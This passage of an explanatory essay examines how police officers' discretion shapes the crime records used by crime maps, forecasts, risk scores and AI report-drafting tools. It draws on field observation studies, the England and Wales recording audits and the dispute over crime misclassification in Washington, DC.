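# Police discretion and data-driven policing: what crime data leaves out, and how data scientists can learn it

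## What police discretion is, and what data-driven policing does with police records

Police discretion is an officer's freedom to choose among lawful responses to a situation, including doing nothing. Data-driven policing is the use of recorded data and software to decide where police go, whom they watch or how supervisors manage officers. The data comes largely from what officers write down, and officers also have discretion over what to record.

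When a resident phones the police about loud music next door, a typical American department's system records the call with a time, an address and a code for noise. If the officer persuades the host to turn the music down, she closes the call with a code and perhaps the word "advised", and the database holds nothing about who was there or what anyone said. If she gives a formal warning, a name may be recorded, depending on the department's forms and whether she fills one in. If she notices a bruise on a guest's arm, asks about it and writes up a suspected assault, the visit adds to recorded crime, meaning the incidents that police learned of, wrote up and classified as crimes. If the host swears at her and she arrests him for disorderly conduct, his name and the charge go into files that may affect him for years. If nobody had called, and she had heard the music while driving past and asked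 the host from her car to turn it down, there might be no entry at all.

A year later, the database will show a quiet address, a violent one or a disorderly one, depending partly on what happened at the party and partly on what the officer chose to do.

Goldstein's *Police discretion* contrasts discretion with a policy of "full enforcement", under which police must enforce every statute and ordinance at all times against all offenders. They may not overlook a violation, let someone off with a warning or do anything else short of an arrest and a charge. Police records would be easier to interpret under this policy. They would still omit violations police never saw, but they would consistently log the ones police did see. An analyst who treats arrests as a count of offenses is assuming something close to full enforcement, usually without saying so.

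The remaining questions are what crime maps, forecasts and scores lose when the people who build them ignore discretion, and how someone with only technical training can learn how officers use it. Officers in a Milwaukee study, *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), thought it essential that data analysts understand their discretionary work.

### Why discretion does not go away

Discussions of police discretion usually start with Lipsky's (1980) *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a book about public services in general. It grouped police officers with teachers, social workers and lower-court judges as "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with people and whose choices become policy in practice. For example, a city may have a written noise policy, but how it affects people at a loud party depends on what the officer does.

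Lipsky argues that managers cannot remove this freedom, first because statutes and regulations cover so much behavior that no officer could make an arrest for every infraction she sees in a day. Everyone therefore expects her to enforce the law selectively. Adding rules does not help much, because a thick and contradictory rulebook lets an officer pick the rule that suits her. The goals behind the rules are also vague. Legislators often leave conflicts between goals, such as keeping order and enforcing the law, to the agency, where individual officers have to settle them. An officer at someone's door might restore order fastest with a quiet word, even though the ordinance might call for a ticket.

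Officers also have little time to decide. Lipsky's example is a bar fight in which the officer cannot stop to find out who started it and so arrests both people. The record then holds two arrests that look alike, though one person may only have been hitting back. Lipsky quotes George Kirkham, a professor who trained and worked as a police officer, on having to make the most critical choices in seconds, knowing that people with plenty of time would judge them later.

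Supervisors are seldom present. They tend to leave officers alone as long as the work seems adequate, and they check what they can count, such as arrests per month. Officers adjust their work or their records to suit these counts. Lipsky mentions police who meet a traffic-ticket quota in a single day, or who reduce serious crime on paper by recording burglaries as larcenies. A rise in arrests might reflect better policing, more crime, or only a change in where officers patrolled. Lipsky concludes that the statistics an agency generates are poor evidence of what they are supposed to measure but good evidence of how the agency itself behaves.

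The book gives an example from American veterans' hospitals, which once could not treat outpatients unless they needed care before an expected admission. Doctors who thought the rule was bad medicine appear to have put patients in that category without planning to admit them. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care openly, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new program. An analyst who took the old list at face value would have overestimated the demand for beds.

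Lipsky sees discretion as useful and often unavoidable, not only as a failure of control. People want the law to respond to individual circumstances, and no set of written instructions could tell an officer how to handle every hostile encounter. Lipsky doubts that officers would go out on the street at all if they had to follow such instructions. He also acknowledges that officers have little discretion in some tasks, such as traffic duty or processing gun permits.

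Lipsky based his argument on observation and case studies across many services, and he did not measure how much freedom patrol officers have. His point about absent supervisors has probably aged worst. Many officers now wear cameras, and Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that, according to experts, AI can analyze hours of footage in minutes. A sergeant who was never at the party could in principle review what happened there. Lipsky's points about vague goals and tangled situations do not depend on whether officers are supervised.

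### Discretion and craft

People often confuse discretion with craft, the knowledge, skill and judgment that officers use in exercising it. Patrol officers gain craft from daily experience, and much of it is unwritten. A recruit and a fifteen-year veteran at the same door have the same legal options, but the veteran may know that the host calms down if nobody raises a voice, or that the neighbor who phoned has been feuding with him since spring, neither of which is likely to be in the database.

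The distinction matters because craft can serve as a check on discretion. Willis and Toronjo (2023), in *Using the Police Craft to Improve Patrol Officer Decision-Making*, propose using what officers have learned from similar encounters to develop standards for judging the quality of their decisions. They present this alongside the older controls of law, bureaucracy, science and the community. The proposal assumes that experience teaches officers useful lessons, which is plausible but needs testing case by case. Lipsky describes police who are lenient with offenders who seem sorry and harsh with disrespectful ones, partly because they take disrespect as a sign that the person will resist. An officer might call that craft, but the person treated harshly may see it as punishment for their tone of voice.

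### What the systems take in and what officers receive

Four kinds of system matter here, and they draw on the officer's choices in different ways.

The simplest data-driven policing tool is the crime map, which plots recorded crime by place. It shows officers and commanders the hotspots, the small areas where recorded crime is concentrated. The map shows only past crime, and its users decide how to respond.

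A crime forecast estimates where or when crime will occur. People often call this predictive policing, though some also use the term for predictions about individuals. The best-known product is PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department began using in 2011. As *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* explains, PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It relied on the "near repeat" effect, the tendency of one crime to bring a spike of similar crimes nearby. Officers saw 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map marking where vehicle theft or theft from vehicles was most likely during their shift. The department used the boxes to guide patrols when officers weren't responding to calls.

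Two Rutgers University criminologists developed Risk Terrain Modeling, which uses the features of places as well as crime data. It gives each small area a value based on the risky features it contains. Because it does not estimate when a crime will happen, it suits efforts to change a place better than it suits directing patrols. If poor street lighting is associated with car theft, for example, the response may be to call the public works department. Its inputs can still reflect officers' decisions, however. A New Jersey project on shootings used retail businesses as one feature, but also drug arrests and the addresses of known gang members. Unlike the presence of a shop, a drug arrest depends on an officer's decisions to look and then to make the arrest.

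Other systems produce risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to offend or be harmed. In Los Angeles, a program named Operation LASER ranked "chronic offenders" by points. Police compiled the list from sources including arrest reports, traffic citations and field interview cards, the notes that officers make about people they stop and question. People received points for violent crime convictions and for contact with the police. Patrol officers got a bulletin on each person giving their physical description, arrest history, gang affiliation and recent police contacts. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, added points for anyone who appeared in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim. Under such a system, an officer who writes a report instead of handling an incident informally also brings the witnesses and victims named in it closer to that threshold.

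London's Metropolitan Police ran a database called the Gangs Matrix, which graded people red, amber or green for their likelihood of gang violence. Before 2019, roughly 38 percent of the people on it were graded green with a score of zero. People on the Matrix were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, although that figure alone does not show that being listed caused the stops.

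The newest kind of software drafts reports, helping officers make the records that the other kinds use. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft narrative. The officer still decides whether the incident deserves a report. Because the draft is based on audio, it will leave out what the officer saw and why she resolved the incident as she did, unless she says it on the recording or adds it afterwards.

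### What is in use, and what departments have dropped

No one has an exact count of departments that use these systems, partly because many say little about them. The direction differs by kind.

Some of the most prominent users of place forecasts have dropped them. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted to ban it in January 2021. Forecasting has continued elsewhere. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, describes the most disciplined forecasting as a natural extension of hotspot patrols, which strong evidence supports. It finds more mixed results for other applications and asks departments to confirm that the tools work.

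Risk scores for individuals have drawn heavier criticism. Los Angeles discontinued Operation LASER after a 2019 audit, and Chicago gave up its "Heat List" of people at high risk of committing a crime or being the victim of one. Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits, though it allows tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. The United States has no comparable national ban, and the practice of singling out individuals in advance continues there. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity. The units pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of a specific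 crime.

More police departments are using AI to draft reports, though some have stopped. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) describes short-staffed departments that have turned to Draft One, which Axon says halves the time needed to write a report. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it, and they found that it did not save time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) objects that nothing suggests the reports are any better, which is a more important complaint for anyone who will later analyze them. Watford found that state legislatures and police departments are still working out rules for AI in policing.

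### Software as a limit on discretion

Many reformers have wanted less discretion, and for good reason. Officials can use it unfairly, but it is also hard to take away. Lipsky describes how the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by race in 1968 with a rule that staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favoring elderly white tenants got around the rule by coaching favored applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, stretching the exceptions, and finding some files while others stayed lost.

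The R Street Institute attributes part of the appeal of data-driven policing to the hope that an algorithm would allocate police more objectively than tradition or instinct. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports a related argument by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a well-calibrated algorithm can act as a "counterweight" to a biased official, and that outsiders can run experiments on it that they could not run on a person. Los Angeles police left arrests out of PredPol's data partly because residents worried about a feedback loop, in which patrols sent out on the basis of past records produce new records that steer later patrols.

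There are also serious arguments for discretion. Public policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out, and discretion lets an official fit the decision to the person and the context. Fixed rules would remove that flexibility, which is why the proper role of algorithms in government remains in dispute.

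The systems constrain officers less than either side tends to assume. A forecast can send an officer to a particular block, but it doesn't affect whether she chats, warns or arrests once she is there. A risk score may influence that choice, but the score is based partly on officers' earlier choices. Operation LASER counted police contacts toward a person's rank, and a 2019 audit, done before the program ended, found gross inconsistencies in how officers applied it.

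## Studies that observed officers at work

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account of American policing was that officers fully enforced the law, an idea that *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) calls a "seductive illusion". Police files did little to correct this account because an officer who let someone go usually wrote nothing down, so researchers had to go out on patrol to observe these decisions.

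In the 1950s the American Bar Foundation, a legal research institute, sent observers to watch police in several Midwestern states. They saw officers routinely decline to arrest people they could legally arrest. A prosecutor, a judge and perhaps a jury will look at an arrest, but probably nobody else will hear about an officer's decision not to make one. In *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (1998), a reprint of a 1960 article, Joseph Goldstein argues that these "low-visibility" decisions largely set the outer limit of law enforcement, since prosecutors, judges and parole boards can use their own discretion only on people whom the police bring in. (He is not the Herman Goldstein who contrasted discretion with full enforcement.)

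Goldstein's article describes police leaving a narcotics suspect alone in exchange for information about another offender. It also describes felonious assaults that police might not pursue unless the victim signed a complaint. The legislature had written the narcotics and assault laws as if officers had to enforce them. Goldstein looked for procedures that would make such choices visible and let others evaluate them continually.

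### How systematic observation works

A few stories about lenient officers cannot show how often officers are lenient, or with whom. In the summer of 1966, the sociologist Albert J. Reiss Jr. ran a much larger study in Boston, Chicago and Washington. In his method, now called systematic social observation, many observers record the same facts about every encounter on the same form so that researchers can count the results. Friedrich's *The Impact of Organizational, Individual, and Situational Factors on Police Behavior* (1977), a dissertation that reanalyzed the data, describes the procedure.

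Reiss's team chose eight precincts, most with high crime rates so that observers would see more encounters per shift. The team looked for both mainly white and mainly African American areas. Nobody can list police encounters before they happen, so the team sampled shifts, usually eight hours long, and had observers record what happened during them. The sample included more busy days and hours than quiet ones, so simple totals from the study overstate how busy officers' weeks were.

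The 36 observers came in equal numbers from law, law enforcement and the social sciences, and all went through the same training. The team assigned them to shifts at random, so if the lawyers recorded more rudeness than the observers from law enforcement, the difference would probably come from the observers and not the shifts.

The observer kept only a simple log during a shift and afterwards filled in a long form on each encounter, with details on up to five of the people involved. The form covered each person's role, the offense and the evidence, how the person behaved toward the officer, what any complainant wanted done, and what the officer did. Waiting until the end made the recording less obvious to officers, but observers had to reconstruct a whole shift from memory and a few notes.

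The forms are comparable only if different observers would code the same event in the same way. The usual check is to have two people code the same encounters, but the share on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose that two observers each code 90 of 100 complainants as civil and 10 as antagonistic, and that they agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, because both call nearly everyone civil. Statisticians often use a measure named Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

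κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two observers each call ten people antagonistic but agree on only five of them, and antagonistic cases may be the ones that a study of conflict most needs to get right.

Only one observer covered each shift in 1966, so nobody could compare two codings of the same encounter. Friedrich instead calculated how much ratings of officers' manner varied with the observer. The same observer also recorded both an officer's opinions and the officer's conduct, so a judgment about one could influence the other. To reduce this influence, Friedrich combined each officer's answers from all of that officer's observed shifts, regardless of who the observer was.

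Observers went on 840 shifts with 589 officers and recorded 5,391 encounters or potential encounters. In 1,436 of these, the officers never dealt with anyone, for example because nobody answered the door. The other 3,955 involved 11,422 members of the public.

Officers knew they were being observed, which may have changed what they did. The team told them it was studying how citizens behaved toward police, which was only half of its purpose. Friedrich reports the usual view that officers behave better than normal when observed, for fear that word will get back to the department, but adds that some may act tougher to impress the observer. Researchers who do this work tend to reply that officers soon forget about the observer, and that observers see plenty of misconduct anyway. That misconduct shows that an observer does not prevent all of it, but an observer may still reduce it, so it is safest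 to read the rates of misconduct in such studies as minimums. The effect on paperwork is harder to guess. An officer might write up a minor theft only because someone is watching.

### When officers wrote a report

Donald Black's *Production of Crime Rates* (1972), first published in 1970, uses the 1966 observations of encounters between officers and complainants to examine when officers wrote crime reports. Official crime rates are based on these reports, and detectives needed one before they would investigate further. Black found that officers' choices varied with the seriousness of the complaint, what the complainant wanted, how close the complainant's relationship with the suspect was, and the complainant's deference and social class.

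In Friedrich's reanalysis, officers wrote a report for 56 percent of complainants in felony and misdemeanor cases where the suspect was absent. The table shows how much this rate varied.

| Complainant | Officer wrote a report | Number of complainants |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it handled informally | 13% | 113 |
| Gave no clear preference | 72% | 313 |
| Wanted official action | 66% | 382 |
| Suspect was family | 23% | 57 |
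| Suspect was a friend or acquaintance | 35% | 118 |
| Suspect was a stranger | 66% | 499 |
| Deferential to the officer | 69% | 153 |
| Civil | 54% | 710 |
| Antagonistic | 38% | 21 |

The complainant's wishes made the largest difference. Friedrich used multiple regression to hold the other factors constant and found that a request for informal handling lowered the reporting rate by more than 40 percentage points. In practice, complainants could prevent a report, but they had less power to obtain one, since officers wrote no report for a third of the people who asked for official action.

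Officers have a sensible reason to go along with a complainant who wants nothing official. Friedrich points out, in discussing arrests, that a reluctant complainant is unlikely to press charges or testify. But the records can then differ for two people who suffer the same assault, because one preferred to settle it quietly. Black described police work as "radically democratic" because officers follow complainants' wishes, and he thought this weakened uniform standards of justice.

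The seriousness of the alleged crime mattered less than one might expect. Across all complainants, officers wrote reports for about 62 percent of those alleging a felony and 49 percent of those alleging a misdemeanor, so more than a third of felony complaints produced no report. When no suspect was present, the gap shrank to about 5 percentage points after the adjustment, small enough to be due to chance.

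The effect of deference was more robust. After the adjustment, the gap between deferential and antagonistic complainants was still about 28 points. Only 21 complainants were antagonistic, too few to give much confidence in the gap's exact size, but Black also found that deference mattered.

Together, these factors explained only about a quarter of the variation in whether officers wrote reports. The rest may come from the officer's mood, the time left in the shift, or something in the complainant's story that the form had no box for.

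### Unequal treatment

If a complainant's manner can affect whether a crime enters the records, race or class might too. Black found that class mattered but saw no evidence of racial discrimination in the writing of reports. Friedrich, using the same observations, found that both class and race mattered. After the adjustment, officers wrote reports about 9 percentage points less often for lower-class complainants than for middle-class ones, and about 8 percentage points less often for African American complainants than for white ones.

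The original researchers organized the data by encounter, whereas Friedrich looked at each citizen separately and adjusted for many factors at once. Friedrich's estimate is therefore probably better, but it is imprecise, and the racial gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Any such gap would lead the records to understate crimes against African American victims.

The results for arrests were different. Officers arrested about 18 percent of the people whom observers classed as offenders. As other writers had suggested, they arrested suspects who were hostile to them far more often than civil ones, 33 percent compared with 15 percent. But hostile suspects tended to face more serious accusations, and after the adjustment the gap fell to about 4 points. The gap between African American and white suspects fell from about 9 points to about 2, and the gap between lower-class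 and middle-class suspects fell from 13 points to about 3. The seriousness of the offense had the largest effect.

The adjusted results may understate how much race affected arrests. If officers were ruder to African American suspects from the start, and some suspects responded in kind, then adjusting for the suspect's hostility would hide part of the effect of the officers' own behavior. The data is also of little use for studying whom officers decided to stop because, as Friedrich notes, the observers recorded too little about situations that officers chose not to enter.

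Departments' patrol assignments also affected the figures. Departments sent two-officer patrols to high-crime areas, where more residents were African American, so African American suspects were more likely to face two officers. Two-officer patrols arrested 21 percent of suspects, and lone officers arrested 13 percent. After Friedrich adjusted for the people and situations the officers encountered, lone officers were about 4 percentage points more likely to make an arrest. An analyst with only the arrest log could easily have concluded that two-officer patrols were the more aggressive.

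### What officers know about people and places

The 1966 forms recorded what officers did and a little of what they thought, but not much of what they knew about the people in front of them. The sociologist Egon Bittner learned about that knowledge by accompanying officers for much longer. In *Citation Classic commentary on ‘The Police on Skid Row’*, Bittner (1987) recalls spending five evenings a week with officers for about eight months. He also spent a couple of weeks on Denver's skid row, a poor downtown district of cheap bars, missions and homeless men. He wanted to find out what police work could be at its best, so his accounts describe the skill of some officers, not that of the average officer.

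Bittner's *Larimer Tours* (1965) contains his notes from Denver, where he rode one Friday in June with a senior officer named Garrison and a rookie. In a movie theater, the rookie stopped a man and began to ask who he was. Garrison noticed and signaled that things were all right. Garrison knew the man had a criminal record, but also that he seemed to have a job and was not in trouble at the time. A risk score built from police files would probably have included the record and left out the job. Garrison told Bittner that a young officer without this knowledge stops the wrong people at the wrong time. He also thought officers should stay in the same area, and that they needed the trust of residents and bartenders to learn anything.

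Bittner (1970), in *Some Elements of Methodical Police Work*, calls this "area knowledge". His example is an officer's account of Jack S., who used to own a store, has a bad marriage and quarrels with his neighbors about parking. Jack and his wife go to the same bar a couple of evenings a week. If the officer sees Jack there alone, he expects him to get very drunk and need taking home. Officers also know the shops, hotels and playgrounds well enough to tell at a glance when something is unusual. Nobody can know everyone in a district, so officers use the people and places they know to make sense of unfamiliar ones.

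Little of this reaches a database. Bittner explains that if an officer takes a drunk man home, the man will not commit or suffer an assault that night, and the department has no way to credit the officer for preventing one. Departments also had no good channels for passing such knowledge upward, so it helped only the officer who had it. Officers regarded it as a personal style and did not press it on colleagues. The shift to radio-dispatched patrol cars gave them fewer chances to acquire it.

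Later work on police craft also considers timing. For *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019) rode along with officers during a trial of crime forecasts in Philadelphia. They follow James Willis and Stephen Mastrofski in defining craft as knowing who will be where and when, how people will react in different circumstances, and how an officer's own actions will affect potential offenders. Software might treat two corners as similar because both have a bus stop and an all-night takeout nearby, but an experienced officer might see them as quite different from knowing who waits for which bus at which hour.

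Officers' knowledge of their area can also be wrong. Ratcliffe and colleagues relay a Los Angeles captain's account of officers who dismiss outside data because, after ten years in an area, they believe they already know where the crime is. They may be right, but an officer who has spent those years at one intersection will have seen more crime there than at places he rarely visited. This is much like the feedback loop that people worry about in software.

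Bittner's notes give other reasons for caution. A sergeant told him that Mexicans and Indians were a bigger problem for law enforcement than African Americans, a generalization that an officer could easily mistake for experience. On the Friday patrol, a woman showed Garrison a court order that barred her husband from her home. The officers told her that they could do nothing unless they caught him in the act. They then found the husband nearby in his car, quite drunk. They talked to him for about twenty minutes, had him walk along the center line of the road, and let him drive away. Garrison may have calmed the man down or left the woman and other drivers in danger. The notes do not cover what happened afterwards, so we cannot tell from them whether he handled the situation skillfully.

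Bittner's notes also show how hard it is to observe an officer's reasons. Later that evening another officer put a sixteen-year-old African American boy in the car and left him there for about twenty minutes while the officers dealt with something else. The officer who had picked the boy up turned out not to know why. Garrison then questioned the boy, harshly at first, learned that he had run away from St. Louis and had no money, and decided to take him to the juvenile hall. Bittner thought Garrison was harsh because the boy was a stranger, not because of his race. Readers have only Bittner's impression to go on, and he had prejudices of his own. In the same notes he wonders how a Mexican could have come to be named Clyde.

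Researchers can learn only so much by asking officers why they acted. Bittner observes that officers nearly always give researchers a legal explanation, and that careful probing shows their interpretation of the law is far from constant. Even a true legal explanation can leave out why the officer acted this time and not the last time.

### Observation through body cameras

Body cameras let researchers observe encounters without riding along with officers, and replay them, but few people have had time to watch the footage. In *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability*, Graham, Alcocer and colleagues (2026) write that there is little evidence that cameras have made police more accountable, in part because reviewing the footage by hand costs too much. Their project trains AI models to analyze footage of traffic stops by the Los Angeles Police Department.

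As in the 1966 study, people first have to decide what to record. The researchers surveyed and interviewed residents, talked to current and former officers, and attended a training session on traffic stops, then used what they learned to write a guide for the annotators who label the footage. The annotators note whether an officer asks "Do you know why I pulled you over?", asks about parole or probation, or implies that a driver doesn't belong in the neighborhood. They also record who is searched, and whether and how the officer asks for consent.

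Written records rarely include this kind of detail. A record might show that a driver agreed to a search, but not how the officer asked. The project can also compare the searches on film with those the officer reported for the same stop. This check is important because research on racial disparities in searches generally assumes that officers' own data is accurate.

Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret for respect than for facts such as whether a search took place, where one of them must be wrong. Two people who disagree about whether an officer was respectful may both be giving an honest view. In the Los Angeles survey, people of all racial groups wanted respect and described it in similar terms, but the interviews suggested that it mattered to them for different reasons. Black and Latino drivers were more likely to fear violence and took respect as a sign that the stop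 would end peacefully, while white drivers worried more about the cost of a ticket. Graham and colleagues therefore want annotators from varied backgrounds, since a model trained only on police officers' labels would reflect only police officers' views.

Annotation cannot recover what happened before the recording began, which may be what made an officer's action reasonable or unreasonable. A camera on the officer's chest also does not capture everything she noticed, and it records nothing if she never turns it on. The police department usually owns the recordings, so researchers need its permission, and Graham and colleagues warn that this can amount to a veto over what anyone studies.

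Cameras also miss the encounters that officers avoid. If an officer sees a car run a red light and decides not to follow it, there is no stop to film and usually no written record. An observer in the passenger seat can see the car run the light and ask the officer why she let it go.

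## What police records leave out, and how that changes a forecast

Most people who work with crime data never ride along with police officers. They get rows from a database, and to judge those rows they have to know how an incident becomes a record.

### From an incident to a row

Suppose a man shoves his former girlfriend outside a shop, takes her phone and walks away. If nobody calls the police and no patrol car passes, the police never learn of it. If a passer-by does call, a call-taker picks a code, perhaps "disturbance", which affects how quickly a car comes. A dispatcher might mistake the call for a repeat of another one from the same street and merge the two. When an officer arrives, the woman may have gone home, or she may say she only wants her phone back, and Black's observations suggest that the officer will then probably not write a report. An officer who does write one has to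 choose a category. The same facts could support robbery, theft, assault or, if the man has been following the woman for weeks, stalking. A sergeant approves the report or sends it back, and someone more senior may change the category later.

An incident can drop out at any of these steps. The expected number of records is therefore the number of incidents, N, multiplied by the chance of getting through each step:

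records = N × k × a × w × c

| Term | The chance that | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| k | police learn of the incident | victims, witnesses, and officers who happen to see it |
| a | an officer attends | call-takers and dispatchers |
| w | the officer writes it up | the officer, often following the complainant's wishes |
| c | the write-up ends in the category for that crime | the officer, supervisors and records staff |

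Each chance applies only to the incidents that got through the steps before it. Suppose police learn of 60 percent of incidents, attend 90 percent of those, write up 80 percent of what they attend and put 90 percent of the write-ups in the right category. The database will then hold only about 39 of every 100 incidents, though none of these rates looks alarming by itself. It will also hold some entries that don't belong, because officers sometimes log an accident as a crime or put a different offense in this category.

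If police records miss the same 61 percent of crimes in every district, a crime map still ranks the districts correctly. Comparisons become unreliable when the chance that a crime is recorded differs between places, kinds of victim or years, because an analyst cannot tell from the totals alone whether a difference comes from recording or from crime.

Unreported crimes are often the largest gap in police records, and the one police have the least control over. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers crimes whether or not victims told the police. In most recent years it has found that victims reported fewer than half of violent crimes and around a third of property crimes. Inspectors in England and Wales have made the most thorough measurements of what is lost after a crime is reported.

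### Recording audits in England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales must follow national rules on which reports to record as crimes, and His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services checks whether they do. The inspectorate's latest results are in *How effectively do the police record crime?*, which covers audits from 2021 to 2025. Inspectors drew a random sample of 19,414 records from calls and online reports by the public. They listened to the calls, worked out which crimes the force should have recorded, and checked whether it had.

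Inspectors estimate that forces recorded 94.8 percent of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5 percent in 2014. Forces recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025, but inspectors judged that about 2.3 percent of recorded crimes should not have been there, such as duplicates or accidental damage logged as criminal damage. Removing these leaves about 5.19 million. If that is 94.8 percent of reported crime, the full total was about 5.47 million, so forces failed to record roughly 285,000 reported crimes.

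The share of reported crimes that police recorded ranged from 86.4 percent in the worst force to 98.1 percent in the best. If these two forces received identical reports from the public, the one with the higher rate would appear to have about 14 percent more crime.

Some kinds of crime are much more likely than others to go unrecorded. Forces recorded 93.0 percent of rapes and 89.9 percent of crimes related to domestic abuse. But when staff closed an incident as "antisocial behaviour personal", a label for nuisance aimed at a particular person, forces recorded only 51.9 percent of the crimes involved. Half of these unrecorded crimes were harassment. Someone had to judge whether a complaint about a neighbor or a former partner was a crime or only a quarrel, and they usually judged it a quarrel or didn't know the rule.

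Police also often record crimes in the wrong category. Inspectors looked at 513 incidents in 16 forces where the victim reported only harassment, stalking, or controlling or coercive behavior. Forces recorded 74 percent correctly, missed 21 percent, and recorded 5 percent as harassment when they were stalking. When the victim reported another crime by the same person at the same time, the rules usually required the force to record the harassment or stalking as the main crime, but in just over half of such cases it recorded the other one. One man reported threats to himself and his new partner after he split from his ex-partner. The force recorded malicious communications instead of stalking. The total number of crimes was right, but an analyst studying stalking would not have found the case.

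Better recording can also look like rising crime. Between 2014 and the 2016–20 audits, the share of reported violence that forces recorded rose from 66.9 to 86.8 percent. That alone would raise recorded violence by about 30 percent, even if violence and reporting stayed the same. A forecasting model trained on those years would count the better recording as part of the trend in violence. The figure for 2023–25 is higher, at 93.6 percent, but the government changed the counting rules in May 2023, and HMICFRS says the two periods are not directly comparable.

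The inspectorate began these audits because of concern that performance targets were damaging crime recording. Some forces also recorded up to 5 percent more crimes than they should have. This often happened in forces that were trying hard to improve, and staff sometimes logged a crime "just in case".

These audits are the best available evidence on the later steps, but they begin with a call or an online report, so they miss crimes that nobody reported and incidents that officers come across on patrol and settle without paperwork. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation notes that inspectors reach each force only every three to five years, so analysts have to guess the rate in between.

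### Disputed categories in Washington, DC

In Washington, the argument over the past year has been about c, the chance that an incident is put in the right category. The Metropolitan Police Department's public crime site covers nine categories of offense and counts only the most serious offense in each incident. If a supervisor changes a theft to "taking property without right", which is not one of the nine, the incident drops out of the public total even though its record still exists.

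According to The Washington Times (2026), a 554-page internal police report released in May found that one captain had done this to 360 theft reports. He admitted labeling crimes improperly and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at crime briefings. A district commander who had reclassified 157 offenses said he did it for accuracy. The investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct over the data, 13 of whom face possible dismissal. The report did not accuse then-chief Pamela Smith of ordering lower numbers, but several officials said her habit of berating people made subordinates willing to change them. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, has denied compromising her integrity over crime figures.

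Federal prosecutors had already looked into the matter. U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro said a review of nearly 6,000 reports and interviews with more than 50 witnesses showed a "significant number" of misclassified reports but nothing that justified a criminal charge, Fox News reported.

Staff of the House Oversight Committee then interviewed eight current and former district commanders in the fall of 2025, and Republicans and Democrats drew opposite conclusions from the interviews. The Republican majority's report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), blamed Smith for undermining the accuracy of the data. The Democratic minority's reply, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), quoted commanders who said that nobody had told them to manipulate anything. Both sides had political reasons for their conclusions, since President Trump had used the allegations to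 justify sending federal agents and the National Guard into the city.

The Democrats' report points out that crime categories can change for good reasons, such as when a camera shows that an event did not happen as the victim described it. It also points out that commanders have a reason to report crime in full. One testified that if he hid crime, the chief would rightly move officers out of his district. Commanders could therefore push the same statistic down because they fear the next briefing, or up because they want more officers.

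The evidence of downgrading is strongest for theft, where the choice between two categories may depend on a judgment about what the taker intended. The evidence is more mixed for serious violence. The Democrats cite a leaked draft of the prosecutors' memorandum that found only ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon, but the internal police report said that one district often misclassified burglaries and armed assaults. Homicide is probably the hardest crime to conceal, and NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* notes that homicides have fallen every year since 2023. Crime in Washington very likely fell, but it is much less certain how far it fell in the categories that supervisors could most easily change.

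No one has yet settled that question. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examined the department's controls but did not test whether past figures were right. It describes a department with few ways to notice a wrongly categorized report. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol chain of command compared each report's category with its narrative and could send reports back. The department closed the unit and did not replace it. The department's records software, Mark43, let authorized users change the category of an approved report without further approval or notice to the officer who wrote it.

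Mark43 logged who edited each report. An analyst could have counted category changes by district, month and editor's rank, but no unit in the department routinely looked at the logs. Forecasters should ask for such logs before building a forecast from a department's data.

The inspectors also found that incidents could be lost before an officer wrote a report. In August 2025 a supervisor thought three calls concerned one event and told a dispatcher to put them under a single number, but they were three separate burglaries close together. The database has all three only because the dispatcher asked for clarification. Staff called such cases uncommon, but no routine check would have found one. The inspector general recommended comparing emergency calls with the crime reports that followed, which would give a rough measure of how often incidents are lost between the two. The department accepted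 every other recommendation but declined this one, saying that call-takers do not know the criminal code and that their codes naturally differ from the officer's. The inspector general replied that such differences would not count as errors and asked the department to reconsider.

Analysts can also go wrong with records that contain no mistakes. For 2025, Washington's public data shows 126 homicides in the city and the FBI's shows 116, and both are correct under their own rules. An assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the city's code and an aggravated assault under the FBI's. The city's public data uses the date of the report, not the date of the crime. If a family comes home on Monday and reports a burglary from Friday night, a forecast of burglary by day of the week will count it on Monday.

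### Leniency in recorded speeds

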